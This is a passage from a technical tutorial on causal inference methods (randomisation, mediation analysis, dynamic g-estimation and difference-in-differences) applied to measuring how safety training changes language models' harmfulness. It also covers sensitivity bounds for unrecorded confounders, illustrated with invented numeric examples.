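Adjusting for the early measurement works if the choice of which models to train is as good as random given that measurement. It fails if the developer also relied on something unrecorded, such as a tester's private impression of the model. It can also fail if the developer acts on its training plan before the measurement. Caetano and colleagues call the necessary condition "no anticipation", meaning that the treatment must not affect anything before it starts. For example, a developer who plans a lot of safety training may also filter the pretraining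 data more strictly. The checkpoint is then already more cautious, and adjusting for its caution removes the effect of the filtering from the estimate. That is a mistake only if the filtering counts as part of the treatment.

### Randomising the training

If a coin toss decides which runs get safety training, the developer can leave out the caution score and recover −0.7 from the unadjusted difference in average harm between runs with and without the training.

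Pre-treatment covariates can still make this estimate more precise. When a fair coin assigns treatment, the propensity is exactly 0.5, so the AIPW estimate is unbiased for any outcome regression, provided the regression is fitted on other runs. The table shows results for 1,000 runs, with caution measured before training as the covariate.

| Outcome regression | Average estimate | Standard error |
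|---|---|---|
| Ignores caution before training | −0.7 | 0.12 |
| Correct | −0.7 | 0.08 |
| Wrong sign for caution | −0.7 | 0.19 |

A good regression is very useful when runs are scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.7, the developer would need about 220 runs without the covariate and about 100 with it.

The effect an experiment measures depends on what is randomised. If all runs start from one checkpoint and differ only in their seeds and the treatment, the result is the effect for that recipe. If they start from many checkpoints, the result is the average effect over those checkpoints.

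Few developers can afford 100 runs of a large model, so most experiments of this kind use small ones. König and colleagues explain that these experiments can measure a causal effect precisely, but only for the small models. Applying the result to larger models requires a separate assumption, which only experiments on larger models can test. They cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But they also cite evidence that small models stop being reliable for choosing training data when other training settings change. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, experiments below that size cannot measure how safety training affects it.

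Replacing the treatment with one that needs less compute can also bias the result. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text for several rounds, because adding the text to pretraining would require training the model again. König and colleagues point out that this tends to overstate how much private text a model would leak if the text had been part of pretraining. An experiment that adds safety data by fine-tuning could likewise misestimate the effect of adding the same data to pretraining.

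### Separating direct and indirect effects

Randomisation gives the total effect but does not show how much of it comes from greater caution. Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning*, derive orthogonal scores for this question. Let M(d) be the caution that a model would have under treatment d, and let Y(d, m) be its harm under treatment d with caution m. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

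- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The difficult term is Y(1, M(0)), the harm from a model that has had safety training but is only as cautious as it would have been without it. No training run ever shows this outcome. To estimate its average, researchers assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

1. Given the pre-treatment covariates X, the treatment is as good as random with respect to both the mediator and the outcome.
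2. Given X and the treatment, the mediator is also as good as random with respect to the outcome.

Overlap must hold as well, so models with and without safety training must both occur at every combination of M and X.

Write g(1, M, X) for the expected harm of safety-trained models, r(X) for the propensity given X, and r(M, X) for the propensity given both M and X. Let h(X) = E[g(1, M, X) | D = 0, X]. The average of the following expression estimates E[Y(1, M(0))]:

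h(X) + (1 − D)/(1 − r(X)) · [g(1, M, X) − h(X)] + D(1 − r(M, X)) / [r(M, X)(1 − r(X))] · [Y − g(1, M, X)]

The researcher first fits g on the safety-trained models, then applies it to the untrained models, whose caution is M(0), and averages the predictions given X to get h. The second term corrects errors in h, and the third corrects errors in g. Because h is fitted to the predictions of g, Farbmacher and colleagues fit the two on separate data.

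In simulations with 200 covariates and 1,000 observations, the method's average estimates of direct and indirect effects were within about 0.01 of the true values, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.84. With 4,000 observations, the spread of the estimates was roughly half as large. The simulated data satisfied sequential ignorability, so these results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Direct and Indirect Quantile Treatment Effects* (2023) extends the approach from averages to other points of the outcome distribution, which could be useful to a developer who cares mainly about the most harmful models.

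In the safety-training example, the coin toss guarantees the first part of sequential ignorability but not the second, because the hidden disposition affects both caution and harm.

| Covariates | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Hidden disposition | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Without data on the disposition, the split is wrong even though the two parts add up to the right total, so a developer who checked the sum against the plain difference in means would not detect the error. They would have to observe the disposition to recover the direct effect of −0.2.

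Measuring caution before training as well doesn't solve this problem. Caution rises by exactly 1 if the model is trained and stays the same if it isn't, so the two measurements together determine whether the model was trained, and there is no overlap.

Recording more of what happens during and after training can also be insufficient. Safety training, the treatment here, may change how a model reasons about a request, and this reasoning may affect both whether the model refuses and how harmful its answer is. If so, the reasoning confounds the relationship between refusal and harm. The scores above can't adjust for it, because Farbmacher and colleagues require X to contain only variables that the treatment does not affect.

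Unlike most social scientists, AI developers can set the mediator themselves. For example, they can instruct both models to write answers of 400 characters, or add the same warning to every answer. This gives the controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], for a chosen value m. If the developer randomises both the model and the length, both parts of sequential ignorability hold by design. But forcing a length may change an answer in other ways. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect also does not generally give the indirect effect, because the effect of safety training may depend on the length.

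### Conversations and agents

If a single model handles a whole conversation, adjusting for the opening prompt can be enough. Adjustment is harder when a router picks a model at every turn, because the user's second message depends on the first answer and affects the router's second choice. The message is therefore a post-treatment covariate for the first choice and a confounder for the second.

In an invented example, a coin toss decides whether a safety-trained model or another model answers the first message. The second message is risky in 20% of conversations if the safety-trained model answered the first, and in 60% otherwise. A router then sends 80% of risky second messages and 20% of ordinary ones to the safety-trained model. The probability that the conversation ends in harm is 12%, plus 30 percentage points if the second message is risky and minus 10 points if the safety-trained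 model answers it.

| Analysis | Effect of first choice | Effect of second choice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression, ignoring the second message's risk | −8.3 points | +5.5 points | −2.8 points |
| One regression, adjusting for that risk | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| Step by step | −12 points | −10 points | −22 points |

A single regression doesn't work, whether or not it adjusts for the second message's risk. Ignoring the risk makes the second choice look harmful, because the safety-trained model gets the risky messages. Adjusting for it hides the benefit of the first choice, which comes entirely from making the second message less risky.

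Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, work backwards instead. In this example, their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the effect of the second choice, adjusting for the second message. This gives −10 points.
2. Remove that effect from the outcome by adding 10 points wherever the safety-trained model answered second.
3. Compare the corrected outcomes by first choice, without adjusting for the second message. This gives −12 points, which is the effect of the first choice when the other model answers second.

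For longer conversations, let Xₜ be the state at turn t, such as the text so far. For each turn t, the researcher uses cross-fitting to predict the final outcome, the treatment at that turn and the treatment at every later turn from Xₜ. They then regress outcome residuals on treatment residuals, starting at the last turn and working backward, each time subtracting the estimated effects of later treatments. A ten-turn conversation needs 65 nuisance functions, 10 for the outcome and 55 for the treatments.

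The method recovers the effect of any fixed sequence of choices on the final outcome. It assumes sequential exogeneity, meaning each choice is as good as random given the recorded history. This is plausible if the router uses only logged text, but not if users switch models out of unlogged frustration. The method also needs a model of how the effects combine, such as by addition, but it avoids multiplying inverse propensities across turns, which can produce enormous weights.

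Errors can still build up across turns, because orthogonality protects each step from small errors in the nuisance functions but not from errors in the effects estimated for later turns. Lewis and Syrgkanis bound the error using a number κ, which is large when a random change in one treatment strongly affects later treatments. For the first of ten turns, the bound includes a factor of about 2 if κ = 0.5 and 1,023 if κ = 2. κ could easily be that large for an agent that edits files or calls tools, because one early action can determine everything it does afterwards. Adding some randomness to the choice at every step would reduce κ.

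Frauen and colleagues similarly describe agents as sequences of actions whose intermediate outputs influence the result. For instance, a developer could use the method to examine whether retrieving more documents at one step improves the final answer.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences may help when a developer can't randomise and doesn't know everything that influenced the decision to train. It compares the change over time in the treated group with the change in an untreated group. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without treatment both would have changed by the same amount on average.

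Suppose several model families each have an old and a new version, and only some developers add safety training in between. Parallel trends may hold only among families whose capability develops in the same way, because more capable models can give more useful harmful answers. But safety training can also lower capability, so the right covariate is the capability the new version would have had without it, which nobody observes for the treated families.

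Caetano and colleagues offer two ways round this. Let C₀ be the capability of the old version and C₁ that of the new one.

**Using the earlier value.** The researcher can ignore C₁ and compare treated and untreated families with the same C₀ if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among families with the same C₀, the capability the new version would have had without safety training is unrelated to whether the developer added that training. The second is that C₁ doesn't help predict the trend in harm once C₀ is known.

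**Reconstructing the missing value.** Families with the same C₀ may still differ in something that affects their later capability, such as the computing budget W. The researcher then assumes that untreated families with the same C₀ and W show how capability would have developed in the treated ones. The calculation uses two nested averages from the untreated families:

- a(C₁, C₀) = E[ΔY | C₁, C₀, D = 0], the expected change in harm given both capabilities
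- b(C₀, W) = E[a(C₁, C₀) | C₀, W, D = 0], the same expectation averaged over the capabilities that would have occurred

The average effect on the treated families is then

E[ΔY | D = 1] − E[b(C₀, W) | D = 1]

In an invented example, harm rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of capability gained. In the treated families, harm falls by 5 percentage points and capability rises by 4 points. Their capability would have risen by 10 points without safety training.

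| Treatment of capability | Assumed gain without safety training | Expected change in harm | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 | +1.0 | −6.0 |
| Capability of the new version | 4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| Capability of the old version | 8 | +1.6 | −6.6 |
| Capability of the old version and budget | 10 | +2.0 | −7.0 |

Only the last row is correct, because budgets affect the outcome here and the treated families have larger budgets. The first two rows are nearly the same, so a researcher who ran the analysis with and without the new version's capability as a covariate might wrongly conclude that the result was robust.

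The DML estimator for this second approach also needs the probability of treatment p(C₀, W) and a weight w(C₁, C₀), which is the average of p/(1 − p) among untreated families with those capabilities. With π for the share of treated families, the estimate is the average of

(1/π) · { D(ΔY − b) − (1 − D) · p/(1 − p) · (a − b) − (1 − D) · w · (ΔY − a) }

The last two terms correct errors in b and a. Cross-fitting works as usual, except that the researcher has to estimate a before b and p before w, so a poor estimate of a can make the estimate of b poor too. The final estimate is consistent if a and b are both correct or p and w are both correct.

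Caetano and colleagues applied their methods to 3,231 American workers, of whom 748 lost a job. Job loss moved people into occupations that paid about 2.6% less, so the treatment affected occupation. In their main analysis, job loss lowered earnings by about 7%. The gap of about 30% mentioned earlier is between this estimate and the one from conventional regressions with fixed effects for people and years. Newer estimators that included or excluded occupation came within 4% of the main result, so most of the gap seems to come from the conventional regressions themselves and not from how they handled occupation.

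This design needs at least two versions of every model, and it estimates the effect only for the families that received the treatment. With three or more versions, researchers can also check that the estimated effect is zero between two versions that both came before the safety training, as it should be. But researchers usually have so few families that this check could easily miss a real difference in trends.

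### How strong would an unrecorded confounder have to be?

Most of these designs assume that the researcher has recorded every relevant confounder. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound on the bias if one is missing:

|bias| ≤ S · √( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) )

Here R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing confounder explains, after accounting for the treatment and the recorded covariates. R²_D plays the same role for the treatment. For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, it measures how much the confounder increases the average of 1/Var(D | covariates), as a share of the increased value. The factor S comes from the data:

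S = √( E[(Y − g)²] · E[α²] )

where α is the AIPW weight. S is large when the covariates predict the outcome badly or the treatment closely. DML can estimate S along with the effect and give a confidence interval for the bound.

We can check the formula on the invented log of 1,000 prompts. Leaving out the kind of prompt moved the estimate from −5.5 to +2.6 points, a bias of 8.1 points. The kind of prompt has an R²_D of 36% and an R²_Y of 5%, and S is 0.51 without it. With these values, the formula gives a bound of 8.5 points, slightly above the actual bias.

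Now suppose the analysis adjusts for the kind of prompt, but the researcher worries about another confounder, such as the user's account history. S is then 0.62. A confounder that explained 1% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could shift the estimate by at most 0.6 points. To bring the estimate of −5.5 to zero, the confounder would have to explain about 8.5% of both. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this threshold the robustness value. The threshold for bringing the edge of the confidence interval to zero is lower, at about 3%.

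Whether 3% is a lot depends on the setting, so they suggest comparing the missing confounder with a recorded one. A missing confounder as informative as the kind of prompt could shift the estimate by about 10 points, more than enough to reverse the conclusion. Their own study of American retirement plans estimated an effect on savings of about $8,000 to $9,000, with robustness values of around 5%.

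### Does the bound cover post-treatment bias?

A bound on omitted-variable bias generally does not account for covariates that training has changed, because it assumes that adding the missing variable to the recorded covariates would make the treatment as good as random. That assumption may fail if one of the recorded covariates is post-treatment.

In the randomised example, suppose the researcher adjusts for the finished model's caution, gets an estimate of +0.3, and correctly guesses that the hidden disposition explains a third of the remaining variation in harm and about 10% of the remaining variation in treatment. The formula then allows a bias of about 0.5, which gives a range from −0.2 to +0.8. This range just reaches the direct effect of −0.2, but the total effect of −0.7 is far outside it. The bound covers the direct effect because that is what the regression would estimate if it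 included both caution and the disposition. A researcher who wants the total effect has to remove caution from the covariates before doing any sensitivity analysis.

Chernozhukov and colleagues handle a post-treatment variable in this way in their retirement example. Employers often match part of what workers pay into a plan, and eligibility affects the amount they match. The analysis does not adjust for the matched amount and treats the employer characteristics that influence both eligibility and matching as the missing variable.

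Researchers who do want the direct effect can use sensitivity analyses designed for mediation. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) describes an earlier one by Tyler VanderWeele. It uses the hidden confounder's effect on the outcome and the difference in the confounder between treated and untreated units with the same mediator and covariates. In the example, each unit of disposition lowers harm by 1, and among equally cautious models, the safety-trained ones have 0.5 less of that disposition. The bias is therefore (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5, and subtracting it from +0.3 gives the correct direct effect of −0.2.

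A researcher would not know these two numbers but could try a range of plausible values. VanderWeele's technique needs every model in the analysis to be correct, whereas *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* proposes a doubly robust method that works even if some of them are wrong. For linear models, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Ding, 2022) provides a robustness value for direct and indirect effects. This value measures how much of the remaining variation in treatment, mediator and outcome a hidden confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero.
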